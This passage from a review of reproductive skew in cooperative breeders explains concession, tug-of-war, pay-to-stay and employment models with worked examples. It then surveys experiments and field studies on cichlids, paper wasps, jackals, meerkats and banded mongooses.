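The table applies this to two strangers who could rear 4 young together. The dominant could rear 1 alone, *b* is 0.25, and the subordinate's outside option varies.

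| Subordinate could rear alone | Its young if the dominant sets the shares | Its young in a tug-of-war with credible threats | Dominant's young in that tug-of-war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.31 |

In the first two rows, the subordinate already gets more by staying than it could elsewhere, so raising its outside prospects from 0.1 to 0.6 makes no difference. In the third row, its threat to leave is credible, and the dominant has to ease off until staying is worth 0.9. The dominant loses only 0.02 young by doing this, because the two now waste less of their output.

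The dominant's threat to evict works in the same way. Suppose two equally strong strangers could rear 3 young together. In a plain tug-of-war each gets 0.75, so an animal able to evict its rival and rear 1 young alone would do so. The subordinate can prevent this by reducing the share of the group's resources it uses to compete from 25% to 18%, which gives the dominant its 1 young and leaves the subordinate with 0.73. Johnstone and Cant's 1999 restraint model, in which subordinates hold back to avoid eviction, describes one region of the wider model. In a second region the dominant holds back, and in a third neither has to. In a fourth, no adjustment makes staying together worthwhile for both, and the group breaks up.

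Cant and Johnstone found that threats matter least when group members are closely related and produce a lot together. These conditions also favour cooperative breeding, so outside options may matter least in the species that skew theorists have studied most. They should matter more in short-lived alliances, in partnerships between species, and in groups whose members add little to the output and can easily find other partners. In such cases, a good alternative can outweigh a lack of strength. Within a stable family group, the division of reproduction depends mainly on which animal can better endure conflict or make it harder for the other to endure.

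All this assumes that both animals know where the thresholds lie. But an animal has reason to exaggerate its readiness to leave or evict, so Cant and Johnstone expect its partner to respond only to signals that disadvantage the animal giving them. Chasing a subordinate, or shutting it out for a while, might make a threat of permanent eviction believable. If low-level aggression serves this purpose, it should change when the animals' outside options change, whereas aggression that is part of the competition for breeding should not. Threats are hard to study because effective ones are seldom carried out, and evictions don't show that the threat of eviction deters subordinates. Banded mongooses often evict subordinates, yet Cant and colleagues found no sign that subordinates hold back to avoid eviction.

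### When the dominant does not know the subordinate's prospects

A subordinate can explore vacant territories on trips away from the group, and it knows its own condition better than the dominant does. *Cooperative breeding and the selection for information sharing among groupmates* (Olivier, Fawcett and colleagues, 2025) adds this private knowledge to the concession model. The dominant still controls breeding, but it may know little about what the subordinate could achieve elsewhere. In the model, dominants concede most, on average, when their information is imperfect.

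For example, suppose a dominant could rear 1 young alone, or 2 together with an unrelated subordinate, and that half of all subordinates could rear 0.3 elsewhere and the other half 0.6. A dominant that could tell the two kinds apart would give each just enough to make it stay, keeping 1.7 or 1.4 young, an average of 1.55. One that could not would do best to offer every subordinate 0.6, twice what the weaker ones needed, and would keep 1.4.

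The dominant's ignorance can hurt subordinates too. If the weaker kind could rear only 0.1 elsewhere, the uninformed dominant would do better to offer every subordinate 0.1 and let the stronger ones go. Groups with stronger subordinates would then never form, although both animals could have gained from them.

Olivier and colleagues conclude that selection will usually favour dominants that find out more and subordinates that reveal less, even at the risk of losing some partnerships. Subordinates related to the dominant have a further reason to hide it, since concessions shrink as relatedness rises. The researchers suggest this may help explain why animals seldom recognise kin directly. They add that a subordinate with good outside prospects is not necessarily a good helper. Some naked mole-rats are built to disperse and others to help, so a dominant might prefer those with poorer prospects.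 The analysis leaves out competition, so it shows only how ignorance affects a dominant that otherwise has full control.

### When effort does not pay in proportion

The tug-of-war model assumes that every unit of effort counts equally, so even a weak subordinate gains something from each bit of competing. Nonacs and Hager trace the model's oddest predictions to this assumption, which are that subordinates always compete harder than dominants, that weaker subordinates compete harder still, and that strangers always use up exactly half their output competing. They think these predictions conflict so obviously with real groups that this may be why almost nobody has tested them.

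The figure of one half depends on the returns to effort. If each animal's effort counts by its square root, strangers use up a third of their output. Reeve and colleagues had tried raising the efforts to different powers and found that skew still hardly responded to relatedness. Nonacs and Hager instead used S-shaped curves, in which a little effort achieves almost nothing, moderate effort achieves a lot, and further effort adds little. They modeled animals that compete in the same way and animals that compete differently, such as a lazy subordinate and an aggressive dominant.

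Almost every prediction then depended on the curves and the animals' strengths. Either animal might compete harder, or the subordinate might give up entirely. The dominant's share could rise or fall with relatedness, and the range of conditions in which subordinates restrain themselves could expand or vanish. In one case, a subordinate nearly as strong as the dominant ended up with the larger share. Some pairs of relatives had no equilibrium. The subordinate escalated, the dominant followed, the subordinate then did better to stop competing, the dominant relaxed, and the cycle began again.

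For most species nobody knows the shape of the curve, and Nonacs and Hager warn that a modeller free to choose it could fit any set of data. Their example is a 2009 model by Rubenstein and Shen, which used the linear tug-of-war to link skew with social stress and whose predictions would not hold under other curves. The exact shares in the tables above therefore illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for any real species. The objection does not undermine the outside option principle, which compares what an animal gets inside the group with what it could get outside, however the amount it gets inside is determined.

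A more recent approach lets the dominant's power evolve. In *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* (2022), rank first produces a baseline inequality, perhaps because high-ranking animals hold better breeding sites. Dominants' interference in subordinates' breeding is a separate trait that can range from none to near-total suppression. A steep hierarchy and a monopoly of breeding can therefore evolve separately.

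### Paying rent to stay

A dominant that can evict its subordinates may demand work from them instead of letting them breed. *The evolution of parental and alloparental effort in cooperatively breeding groups* (Kokko, Johnstone and Wright, 2002) gave the first formal model of this idea, known as pay-to-stay. In the model, the dominant evicts any subordinate whose help falls below a certain level. A subordinate may have no young at all, but the prospect of inheriting the territory if it outlives the dominant can be enough to keep it there.

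Help counts as rent only if it exceeds what the subordinate would give anyway. In one worked case, the two have a relatedness of 0.25, and an idle subordinate reduces the group's output by 0.2 merely by being there. Left to itself, the subordinate would contribute help worth 0.186, because some of the young are its kin. What happens next depends on its chance of finding a vacancy elsewhere:

- Below 0.50, the dominant accepts this voluntary help, although it does not quite cover the loss, because eviction would probably ruin a relative.
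- Between 0.50 and 0.57, the dominant would evict unless it got more help. The subordinate pays, and the rent rises from 0.186 to 0.202 across this range.
- Above 0.57, the subordinate leaves.

In the middle range, better prospects outside the group increase the rent, because the dominant has less reason to protect a relative that could manage elsewhere. The rent is also modest, because the threat of eviction is credible only while eviction would benefit the dominant. The subordinate therefore needs to give only enough to make itself worth keeping.

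Kokko and colleagues expect a subordinate to help as rent mainly where it is not closely related to the dominant, both are likely to live long, vacancies are moderately scarce, and a subordinate that doesn't help does harm. A dominant with a helper can work less and live longer, which delays the subordinate's inheritance and could undermine the arrangement. In their calculations, though, this delay prevented groups from forming only in borderline cases.

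### Paying for work that the dominant cannot check

Eviction is a useful threat only if the dominant can see how much the subordinate is helping. When the dominant cannot see this, Bowles and Hammerstein's employment model applies. In their main example, an older male martin depends on a yearling's work because he cannot bring enough food for two females' broods.

The model has two stages. In the first, the older male sets the fraction *c* of the brood that the yearling fathers. In the second, the yearling chooses his feeding effort *f*. He gains *cf* in young, but feeding exposes him to predators, and the risk of losing his future breeding grows with the square of *f*. If this expected loss is set at *f*²/2 for simplicity, the yearling does best when *f* equals *c*, so a male that has fathered half the brood feeds it half as hard as he would if every chick were his. The older male gains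 (1 − *c*)*f* from the brood. Since *f* equals *c*, his gain is (1 − *c*)*c*, which is greatest when *c* is one half.

| Yearling's share of the brood | Its feeding effort | Older male's gain from the brood | Yearling's gain, net of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the yearling's prospects elsewhere are worth only 0.02. It would accept 20% of the brood, but the older male does better by leaving it 50%, which gives the yearling about six times what it could get elsewhere. If those prospects are worth more than 0.125, the older male has to leave it just enough to match them, as in Vehrencamp's argument. If they are worth more than 0.5, the older male gains nothing from the arrangement.

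Even with this surplus, the yearling ends up with a sixth as much as the older male, who also has his own brood, worth 0.5 to him. The Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0 for equality to 1 for monopoly, is 0.71. Bowles and Hammerstein compare this to wealth inequality in many modern economies. Both males would gain if the older one gave up slightly more of the brood and the yearling fed it slightly harder, but birds cannot enforce such a bargain.

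The model works only if the yearling has some idea of its overall share of the brood, even though it cannot tell which chicks are its own. Otherwise, a larger share would not make it work harder. The older male must also be able to limit his own matings, and the female must accept the result. Bowles and Hammerstein infer that she does from reports that female martins seek to mate with older males.

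The yearling gets a surplus only because the older male cannot check or compel its feeding. If he could require an effort of 1, he would have to leave the yearling only 52% of the brood, enough to cover the risk (0.5) and its outside option (0.02). The yearling would work twice as hard for a net gain of 0.02 instead of 0.125, and the older male's gain from the brood would rise from 0.25 to 0.48.

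The same condition determines whether the yearling benefits from becoming more useful. If each unit of feeding raised twice as many chicks, an unsupervised yearling's net gain would rise from 0.125 to 0.5, while a supervised yearling would still get 0.02. In the tug-of-war model as well, a subordinate gains from higher output only because the dominant cannot fix the subordinate's share. A dominant that controls the shares, sees the work and can compel it has no reason to give an unrelated subordinate more than its outside option, however much the dominant depends on the help.

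## Experiments that change whether subordinates can leave

In most of the models described so far, a subordinate's prospects outside the group affect what happens inside it, either by setting the subordinate's share of the breeding or by making its threat to leave credible. Biologists can rarely measure those prospects exactly, but they can sometimes change them, for example by adding a place to nest. The idea behind such experiments is older than the models' equations. Emlen's ecological constraints hypothesis, proposed in 1982, holds that young animals stay at home and help when something in the environment makes independent breeding difficult, such as a shortage of territories or mates, or predators that make travel dangerous.

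People often conflate the claim that poor prospects outside keep subordinates in groups with the claim that poor prospects also raise skew. The second claim comes from the concession model, in which a dominant need not give much of the breeding to a subordinate that has nowhere else to go. But poor prospects could keep subordinates in a group without raising skew, since a trapped subordinate may still win some of the breeding by competing for it, as in the tug-of-war model.

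### Subordinates leave when they have somewhere to go

*Neolamprologus pulcher* is a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika. Pairs defend a territory with the help of smaller subordinates, which guard the eggs and young and drive off intruders. *Cichlids do not adjust reproductive skew to the availability of independent breeding* (Heg, Bergmüller and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment on 32 groups in a large ring-shaped tank. Each group had a breeding pair, a larger helper and a smaller helper, all unrelated to one another.

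The helpers, but not the breeders, could swim through slots into an empty compartment that four groups shared. These fish lay their eggs on hard, sheltered surfaces, so the researchers placed halved pots in four of the eight shared compartments and left the rest bare. After 23 days they moved the pots to the other four compartments and ran the experiment for another 23 days. Some helpers, mostly the larger ones, formed pairs and bred in the compartments with pots, while helpers visited the bare compartments but did not breed there.

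Each compartment had pots in one period and none in the other, so the pots almost certainly allowed the helpers to breed on their own. But a tank has no predators, and in the lake a helper that could see a vacant site would still have to survive the journey to it.

Subordinate paper wasps can also leave when a spare nest is available. In spring, mated *Polistes dominula* females (*dominulus* in older work), called foundresses, come out of hibernation and start nests alone or in small groups. The females in a group form a ranking, and the top female lays most of the eggs and does the least work. In *Two experimental tests of the relationship between group stability and aggressive conflict*, Tibbetts and Reeve (2008) gave the subordinate on each of seven two-female nests in New York State a spare nest nearby. For five of them, they attached a comb 15 to 20 centimetres away after removing its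 owner. For the other two, they removed a lone neighbour from her comb. A spare comb is valuable because its brood will emerge as workers and raise the new owner's young. Within a week, six of the seven subordinates had moved to the spare comb, at least temporarily.

A wasp can also leave by joining another group. Grinsted and Field (2017), in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, studied the same species in southern Spain, where thousands of females nest along cactus hedges. On 32 nests, they waited for a new female to join, then removed the nest and all the other wasps. They removed another 34 nests and released only one low-ranking subordinate from each. At least 24 of the joiners and 17 of the subordinates went on to join other nests or to start new ones with partners. Only one wasp from each set started a nest alone.

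This matters for the formulas, which usually define the outside option as the number of young a subordinate could rear alone. In field experiments described in *Biological markets in cooperative breeders* (2017), their second set, Grinsted and Field found that wasps had other nests available where they could have reproduced as well as in the ones they chose, and far better than alone. In the earlier example of the concession model, an unrelated subordinate that could rear only 0.1 young alone needed 5% of the pair's 2 young to stay. If it could instead expect 0.5 young in another group, it would need 25%. A researcher who considered only solitary nesting would therefore expect too much skew.

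Golden jackals are a less tidy case because a disease, not an experimenter, changed their prospects. On the short-grass plains of the Serengeti in Tanzania, jackal pairs raise pups with the help of some of the previous year's offspring. Parvovirus, which kills pups, reached the area in about 1985. *Reproductive options in cooperatively breeding golden jackals (Canis aureus)*, which covers 36 litters between 1977 and 1990, estimates that the constraint on leaving then eased threefold, because many more breeding places became available for each young jackal. Some yearlings still continued to help.

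The researchers conclude that the parents were winning a conflict over what their offspring should do. They estimate that before the virus arrived, a parent gained about 0.29 in inclusive fitness from a yearling that helped and about 0.04 from one that left to breed, so parents had much more reason to keep helpers than to let them go. They may be right, but the virus also changed how many pups there were to feed and how likely they were to live, so it altered the value of helping as well as the chance of leaving. The date of the virus's arrival is also uncertain. Vets first recorded the disease in police dogs 250 kilometres away in 1985, and the only evidence of exposure in the study area is one adult jackal with antibodies in 1990. The helpers also stayed only briefly, and all but one disappeared from their parents' territory after about six months of helping.

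### A better exit did not change who bred

The cichlid experiment also tested the claim about skew. Of the concession, restraint and tug-of-war models in their simplest forms, only the concession model predicts that unrelated helpers will get a larger share of the breeding when they have somewhere else to go. Heg and colleagues used genetic tests to identify the parents of 1,185 young.

| | No breeding sites outside | Breeding sites outside |
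|---|---|---|
| Young tested | 503 | 682 |
| Fathered by the group's own male helpers | 8 (1.6%) | 49 (7.2%) |
| Mothered by the group's own female helpers | 30 (6.0%) | 0 |
| Fathered by male helpers from other groups | 11 (2.2%) | 4 (0.6%) |
| Broods in which any helper had young | 7 of 20 | 3 of 24 |

The 49 young in the second row are weak evidence of a concession to males, because they all came from two broods. One large helper fathered all 30 young in the first, and a small helper fathered 19 in the second. After allowing for differences between groups, the researchers found no effect of the breeding sites on the males' share. With both sexes combined, the groups' own helpers produced 7.6% of the young when there were no breeding sites outside and 7.2% when there were.

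Only seven helpers bred in their own groups during the experiment, so these percentages are rough. A rise from 5% to 25%, like the one calculated above for a subordinate that could join another group, would probably have been visible, but a rise of a few points would not. Other patterns fit the tug-of-war model better than the concessions model. Larger male helpers were more likely to breed than smaller ones, and males bred in more broods than females, probably because a male can release sperm in a moment while a female has to spend time laying. The breeders evicted none of the helpers that had bred.

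Parts of the set-up could have hidden a real effect. Helpers that spent their days in the spare compartment might have had fewer chances to breed at home, but Heg and colleagues found that time at home made no difference. They also removed the eggs every second day so that the presence of young would not alter the fish's behaviour. As a result, helpers could not increase the number of young the breeders raised during the experiment, which is the usual reason for a dominant to want to keep them. The species may also be a poor test of the concession model, which assumes that dominants control how much subordinates breed. A breeder that cannot stop a helper from releasing sperm lacks that control.

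Heg and colleagues suggested another explanation, that the breeding female might lay extra eggs so that there are enough for both the breeding male and a male helper to do better by staying together. Across 257 broods, average clutch size was the same with and without breeding sites outside. But with sites outside, females laid larger clutches if the larger helper was male and smaller ones if it was female.

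Hamilton and Heg (2007), in *Clutch-size adjustments and skew models*, worked out what would follow if females adjusted their clutch size. In their transactional models, a female must sometimes lay more eggs than would otherwise be best for her, or the group will break up. She then lays just enough for the group to rear as many young as the two males would rear apart, so each male gets exactly what he could have had elsewhere. If the males are of equal quality and evicting the subordinate does the dominant no harm, the subordinate's share is *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is his chance of finding a place to breed. This share does not depend on relatedness or on which male sets it.

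That result doesn't explain the cichlids very well. If *x* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the subordinate's share rises from 17% to 38%. So although extra eggs can keep a group together when its members have good alternatives, the subordinate should still get a larger share of the young as his alternatives improve. The female's response makes the experiment harder to interpret but doesn't explain its null result.

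The only earlier experiment of this kind was on a bee, and it also found no effect. In *Tug-of-war over reproduction in a social bee*, Langer, Hogendoorn and Keller (2004) studied *Exoneura nigrescens*, an Australian species in which several females share a nest. They altered three factors that are important in the models, including relatedness and the difficulty of nesting alone. The difficulty of nesting alone did not affect how evenly the females bred. Relatedness did, but in the opposite direction from what concession models predict. Closer relatives shared breeding more evenly, and each female produced more young, as one would expect if relatives waste less effort competing.

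Neither experiment supports the claim that skew rises when subordinates cannot leave. The experiments cover only two species, and in both it may be that no animal fully controls breeding. But trials of this kind should have shown an effect if animals adjusted breeding shares to each other's prospects from week to week.

### Subordinates with better exits worked less

Besides letting a helper breed more, a dominant that wants to keep it could attack it less or accept less work from it. The experiments found more change in aggression and work than in breeding.

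Grinsted and Field note that the larger helpers in the cichlid experiment became less submissive towards the breeders when they had breeding sites to go to. These helpers were also the most likely to leave. Although they gained nothing measurable in breeding, having somewhere to go apparently let them show less deference.

Tibbetts and Reeve counted darts, lunges, bites and other attacks among the New York wasps for two hours before they provided the spare comb and for two hours the next day. The dominant attacked the subordinate less often once the comb was there, but the subordinate's attacks on the dominant did not change significantly. On five other nests, the researchers attached a comb and immediately removed it. Aggression did not fall on those nests, so the disturbance itself was not the cause.

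Their explanation is that a spare comb leaves the two with less breeding to compete over. If a group can rear 10 young, and the dominant needs at least 3 to stay and the subordinate at least 2, they can compete over the other 5. If the comb raises the subordinate's minimum to 4, only 3 are left, and the subordinate is more likely to leave if the dominant competes hard. The dominant therefore does better to compete less.

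The evidence is weaker than this account suggests. Dominant wasps are much more aggressive in hot weather, so Tibbetts and Reeve had to adjust the attack counts for temperature, using a line fitted to a handful of nests. Before the adjustment, the dominants' attacks fell by an average of 29 an hour, with a standard error of 36. In two of the colonies the dominant was also seen on the new comb, so the comb was not available only to the subordinate. The experiment also measured attacks rather than eggs, and a subordinate that is attacked less may not lay more eggs.

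In a companion experiment, the two researchers made the subordinate more necessary to the nest without changing her ability to leave. They removed all but the top two females from ten nests that had started with three to five. This left fewer adults to feed the same brood, so each remaining wasp mattered more to the nest's success. The dominant and the subordinate then attacked each other more.

This result conflicts with the expectation that a needed subordinate will get gentler treatment. Tibbetts and Reeve think it fits the same pattern, since a pair that gains more by staying together can fight harder without breaking up. The dominant may also have been driving her last helper to work harder, but they doubt this because wasps that spend more time on the brood usually fight less. Under either explanation, the subordinate's usefulness did not protect her, though a spare comb seems to have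 protected her a little.

Grinsted and Field studied work directly. Foraging is dangerous, and subordinate wasps that forage more die sooner and lose the chance to inherit the nest, so they prefer to forage less than the dominant would like. The researchers divided nine stretches of the Spanish population into three sets of three and watched 43 nests that they left untouched. In one set they changed nothing. In another they removed between half and three-quarters of the surrounding nests with all their residents, which freed nesting spots. In the third they removed nests in the same way but released one wasp from each, which left homeless females looking for partners.

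After the third treatment, subordinates on the untouched nests foraged significantly less than those in the unchanged areas and brought back less food. Where the researchers had only freed nesting spots, foraging fell slightly, which could easily have been chance. A vacant spot was of little use without other wasps to share it, because a lone foundress usually fails. Of the released females whose choices the researchers recorded, 18 started new nests and 9 joined the nests under observation, so more of them were potential partners for a subordinate that left than replacements for her.

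This result runs against one prediction from the previous section. In Kokko and colleagues' pay-to-stay model, a subordinate with better prospects elsewhere may have to help more to stay, because a related dominant has less reason to shelter it. Subordinates among these wasps helped less. Grinsted and Field attribute this to competition between dominants, all of which gain from having more helpers and can take on a new one without turning another away. In this respect the wasps are closer to the bidding game, in which dominants compete for the same helper, than to a model with a single dominant.

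Easier hunting with fewer nests nearby probably does not explain the drop in foraging. The two treatments thinned the nests equally but had different effects, and the subordinates brought home less food, not the same amount for less effort. The wasps might instead have taken the disappearance of their neighbours as a sign of danger and stayed to guard the nest. Grinsted and Field think this unlikely, since larger groups of paper wasps do not seem to defend a nest any better. But it is harder to rule out than easier hunting, because wandering females can try to take over a nest, and the treatment that reduced foraging was also the one that released such females.

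Nobody knows whether the dominants noticed the change. The subordinates may have worked less simply because they had less to lose. Wasps that were attacked more did forage more, as they would if dominants used aggression to enforce work, but attacks and foraging both vary with rank, so the correlation does not establish cause.

The wasps may have bargained over work partly because there was little else to bargain over. In *Using social parasitism to test reproductive skew models in a primitively eusocial wasp*, Green, Cant and Field (2014) found that dominants on ordinary nests of this species, also in southern Spain, laid about 90% of the eggs. A subordinate's main hope is to outlive the dominant. Foraging less improves her chance of doing so without adding to the eggs she lays, so skew measured over one spring would not show the gain.

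### Where the shortage comes from

The jackal study shows how much a shortage of breeding places can depend on the number of young animals competing for them, whereas the ecological constraints hypothesis treats the shortage as a fact about the environment. To estimate a young jackal's chance of finding a territory, the researchers added up the chances that each nearby breeding place would fall vacant and divided the total by the number of young animals that might compete for those places. Suppose there are 20 breeding places, each with a one-in-five chance of coming free, and 40 young jackals. The expected number of vacancies is 4, or 0.1 for each competitor. If disease leaves only 13 young alive, each has about 0.3. The constraint has eased threefold without any new territories or adult deaths.

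In this calculation, breeders' lifespan matters as much as the amount of land. This lends some support to the main criticism of the hypothesis, that a species' life history (how long its members live and how quickly they breed) predicts cooperative breeding better than local shortage does. In many species, habitats fill up but the young wander or wait alone for a vacancy instead of staying to help. Where adults live long and produce few young, vacancies open slowly year after year, and waiting at home can be a sensible way to get one.

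Some comparative evidence supports this. Hamilton and Heg note that cooperative breeders generally lay smaller clutches than solitary species. But mammals do not fit a simple rule linking cooperation to slow breeding. The comparative reviews cited in the jackal study link cooperative breeding in mammals to females that have several young in a litter, and to monogamy, which makes the helpers full siblings of the pups they feed. Even without a shortage of territories, a jackal mother with a large litter has more use for a helper, and a helper with monogamous parents has more reason to help.

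The two explanations are compatible. Life history may explain why helping is common in some lineages and absent from others, while local shortage explains which animals stay in a given year. An experiment with spare pots or combs can only test the effect of shortage, because every animal in it has the same life history. For example, finding that cichlids leave when they can doesn't explain why most fish never had helpers.

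The experiments were also short. The cichlids had the breeding sites for 23 days and the New York wasps were filmed for a few hours, so the trials tested whether living animals adjust when each other's prospects change. Selection could instead have set the typical share of reproduction over many generations, based on the prospects subordinates usually had. Adding a few breeding sites would then change nothing, even if constraints had shaped skew in that species. Nonacs and Hager's review allows for this, since it found that skew theory is better at predicting differences between populations or species than changes within groups. To test it, a researcher would have to keep extra breeding sites available for generations, in a species that breeds fast enough to show the result.

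## Long-term field studies of suppression and eviction in mammals

The experiments with spare nests lasted days or weeks, but some field projects have followed wild mammals for decades, long enough to record which subordinates breed, which ones the dominants drive out, and what becomes of them. Two of these projects study mongooses. *Increased food availability raises eviction rate in a cooperative breeding mammal* (Dubuc, English and colleagues, 2017) used 20 years of records from more than 60 groups of meerkats in the Kalahari region of South Africa. In Uganda, Cant and colleagues used records of more than 1,400 banded mongooses from 1995 to 2008. The animals in both populations let people stand within a few metres, and they will step onto scales for a little egg or milk, so researchers can spot a pregnancy, date a birth closely and notice when a female has spent a night away from her group.

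### How dominant meerkats stop others from breeding

Meerkats live in groups of up to 50. One dominant pair does most of the breeding, and the others babysit and feed the pups. In 2001 the Cambridge biologist Tim Clutton-Brock and colleagues published an analysis of seven years of records covering more than 400 meerkats in some 20 groups. Scientific American's *Explaining Cooperative Breeding* reported that the dominant female produced around 80% of her group's litters, although subordinate females were physically able to breed. According to *Exceptional endocrine profiles characterise the meerkat*, subordinates routinely become pregnant, but dominant females produce over 80% of the pups that reach independence.

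Part of this difference would exist without any interference. Many subordinates live among male relatives and have no unrelated mate, so they seldom conceive.

When a subordinate gives birth, a pregnant dominant female typically kills the litter, which would otherwise compete with her own pups for the helpers' care. Pregnant subordinates also kill the dominant's newborn pups. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog (Canis familiaris)* cites a comparison by Lukas and Huchard of 289 mammal species. Observers had recorded infanticide by females in 89 of them. It was more common in species that live in groups, and close relatedness did not necessarily prevent it.

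Other females can endanger a dominant meerkat's litter, so she has a reason to remove them before she gives birth. She attacks subordinates more often as the birth approaches, and usually drives out the older ones one to three weeks before it. Young, Carlson and colleagues (2006) found in *Stress and the suppression of subordinate reproduction in cooperatively breeding meerkats* that after repeated chases and attacks, the expelled females' stress hormones rose sharply, they conceived less often, and they lost more of their pregnancies. According to Scientific American's *Reproductive Rule*, the exile lasted three weeks on average, and dominants targeted females that were older, pregnant or only distantly related to them.

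Stress does not seem to explain why subordinates breed so little while they live in the group, since their droppings contain about the same level of stress hormone traces as the dominants' do. Their oestrogen levels are lower, however, and this is only partly because they are younger, thinner, less experienced or short of unrelated mates. Young and colleagues suggested that some dominants use stress as a backup when subordinates' own restraint lapses. Restraint makes sense for a subordinate meerkat if the dominant would probably kill her litter anyway. A female that holds back for this reason is responding to a threat, even if observers never see the dominant attack her, so counting attacks would underestimate the dominant's responsibility.

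### What a dominant gains when no one else breeds

Observers had often noticed that dominant females did worse when subordinates bred, but this did not establish cause, because an ageing dominant might both rear poor pups and fail to control her rivals. In *Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats*, Bell, Cant and colleagues (2014) tested for a causal effect by preventing subordinates from breeding.

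The researchers worked with 12 wild groups. In six, they injected every subordinate female over 180 days old with a long-acting contraceptive, three times over nine months. They injected subordinates in the other six groups with salt water. The next year they swapped the treatments. No treated female conceived in either year, while 14 untreated females conceived in each. The experiment covered 59 breeding attempts by dominant females, 26 of them in groups where the subordinates could not breed.

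In those groups, the dominants attacked subordinates less often, interrupted their foraging less and were less likely to evict them. The dominants also caught more food per minute and gained more weight during pregnancy. Their pups were heavier when they first left the burrow and grew faster over the following weeks. There were more adult female helpers per pup, and each helper brought more food, while the dominants fed the pups no more than before.

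These results support two assumptions that theorists had mostly taken for granted. Breeding by subordinates reduces a dominant's success, partly because a pregnant helper does less for other pups. Suppression also harms the dominant, who eats less when she has rivals to chase. This harm makes meerkats a closer fit to the tug-of-war model than to the concession model.

The contraceptive changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from less fighting and how much from better help. Bell and colleagues also do not know how the dominants recognised that their subordinates were infertile, though smell is the most likely cue. However, pups were heavier when more subordinate females nursed them, and treated groups had fewer nursing subordinates. A subordinate's pregnancy can therefore benefit the dominant's pups, as long as the subordinate's own pups do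 not survive to share the milk.

### Whether dominants spare the helpers they need

The 2001 analysis found evidence against the idea that dominants let subordinates breed in order to keep them as helpers. Subordinates that bred did not necessarily help raise the dominant's next litter and did not always stay in the group, and the females that dominants drove out were often not breeding. Clutton-Brock and colleagues concluded that subordinates breed when they win a struggle with the dominant. The staying-incentive formula supports this conclusion, since a dominant in full control would often have no reason to let a close relative breed if that relative had poor prospects elsewhere.

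A dominant female who doesn't let subordinates breed might still tolerate more of them when she is short of help. *Group size and the suppression of subordinate reproduction in Kalahari meerkats* (2008) tested the prediction that dominants would restrict subordinates more in larger groups, where each extra helper matters less. Dominants were more likely to evict subordinates from large groups. This is the best evidence from meerkats that being needed gives a subordinate some protection, but large groups also contain more females old enough to breed and more animals looking for food, which could also explain the evictions.

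Dubuc and colleagues found that better-fed dominants evicted more subordinates, the opposite of what we would expect if dominants evicted them to leave more food for themselves. In records of 154 pregnancies, the dominants that foraged most successfully evicted more. The researchers then gave ten pregnant dominants one hen's egg a day during the second half of pregnancy and compared these pregnancies with 18 in which dominants got no extra food. The fed dominants evicted about two more subordinates each, and evicted them about two weeks closer to the birth. They gained no more weight than the others, so they may have spent the extra energy on driving rivals out.

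A dominant may therefore leave subordinates alone simply because she lacks the energy to chase them. In a dry year, an observer could mistake this lack of energy for tolerance, or for dependence on her helpers. The result also conflicts with a claim in the review *Social competition and selection in males and females* that suppression sometimes eases when food is plentiful. But only the dominants received the eggs, which would have increased their advantage over the subordinates in a way that a good season for everyone might not.

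Another pattern in the records suggests that dominants may take their need for help into account. Dominants with more male subordinates, who also help with the pups, evicted more females, even after Dubuc and colleagues controlled for the number of females in the group. In the smaller feeding experiment, this pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance. In work described by Nature Today, Ben Dantzer and colleagues manipulated stress in subordinate meerkats and concluded that a dominant that stresses her subordinates may suppress their helping as well as their breeding.

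If an evicted meerkat tries to return before the dominant female has given birth, the dominant usually drives her out again, since she is a threat to newborn pups. After the birth, when there are pups to feed, the dominant may let her back in, but will usually evict her again at the next pregnancy. Many evicted females never return. Some die, and others found new groups with unrelated males. While they are away from the group, evicted females are more stressed and lose weight.

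Dubuc and colleagues note that subordinate female meerkats never leave voluntarily. Buston and colleagues' rule predicts that such an animal should try to take over the territory instead. Similarly, a calculation from more than 13 years of meerkat records found that, in any given year, a subordinate daughter would gain more inclusive fitness by displacing her mother than by staying as a helper. Yet daughters seldom displace their mothers, most likely because a challenge would probably fail and failure would harm the daughter more than the simplest version of the rule allows.

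### Banded mongooses and the threat of eviction

Cant and colleagues analysed 306 banded mongoose litters and found that an average of 3.4 females gave birth per litter, or 71% of the adult females in the group. Each group has one to five older females that dominate the rest but have few means of stopping younger females from breeding. They do not interfere with the younger females' matings or keep them from food or dens. Because most females give birth on the same day, a dominant female that killed pups would risk killing her own.

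Dominant females benefited at first when other females bred, because the more females gave birth, the more likely at least one pup was to survive to leave the den. Once out of the den, pups in large litters competed for food. Genetic tests on pups from 65 breeding attempts showed that fewer of the dominants' own pups survived to three months when many females bred. Across all litters, the average number of surviving pups per mother was highest when two to seven females bred.

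The dominants responded by evicting females in large numbers. Cant and colleagues recorded 31 evictions, which drove out 186 females of breeding age, an average of six at a time from groups that had contained about nine. Pregnant females were more likely than others to be evicted, and the chance of an eviction rose steeply with the number of females able to breed. In this species, being useful seems to protect younger females only while there are few of them.

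In 18 of the evictions, all the females eventually came back. In nine they all left for good, which reduced the average number of females in the group from 9.3 to 3.9, and in the other four only some returned. Of 32 females that were pregnant when evicted and later rejoined their groups, 25 (78%) aborted before returning. Those that aborted within a week were more likely to return than those that did not. Abortion might be a side effect of stress or a way of getting back in, and we cannot tell which from the records. *Elevated glucocorticoid concentrations during gestation predict reduced reproductive success* provides separate evidence that stress matters, reporting that subordinate females with higher levels of stress hormones during pregnancy bred less successfully.

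Eviction does reduce breeding, and under the restraint model the threat of eviction should too. If the threat worked among banded mongooses, each female should have been less likely to give birth when the group contained many potential breeders, since eviction was then likely. Cant and colleagues checked 258 opportunities to breed among 55 females and found no such effect. Evicted females that returned were as likely to be pregnant at the next breeding attempt as they had been before the eviction.

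This test could miss females that held back from breeding to the same degree no matter how likely eviction was. But 71% of females bred on an average attempt, so there was not much restraint to miss.

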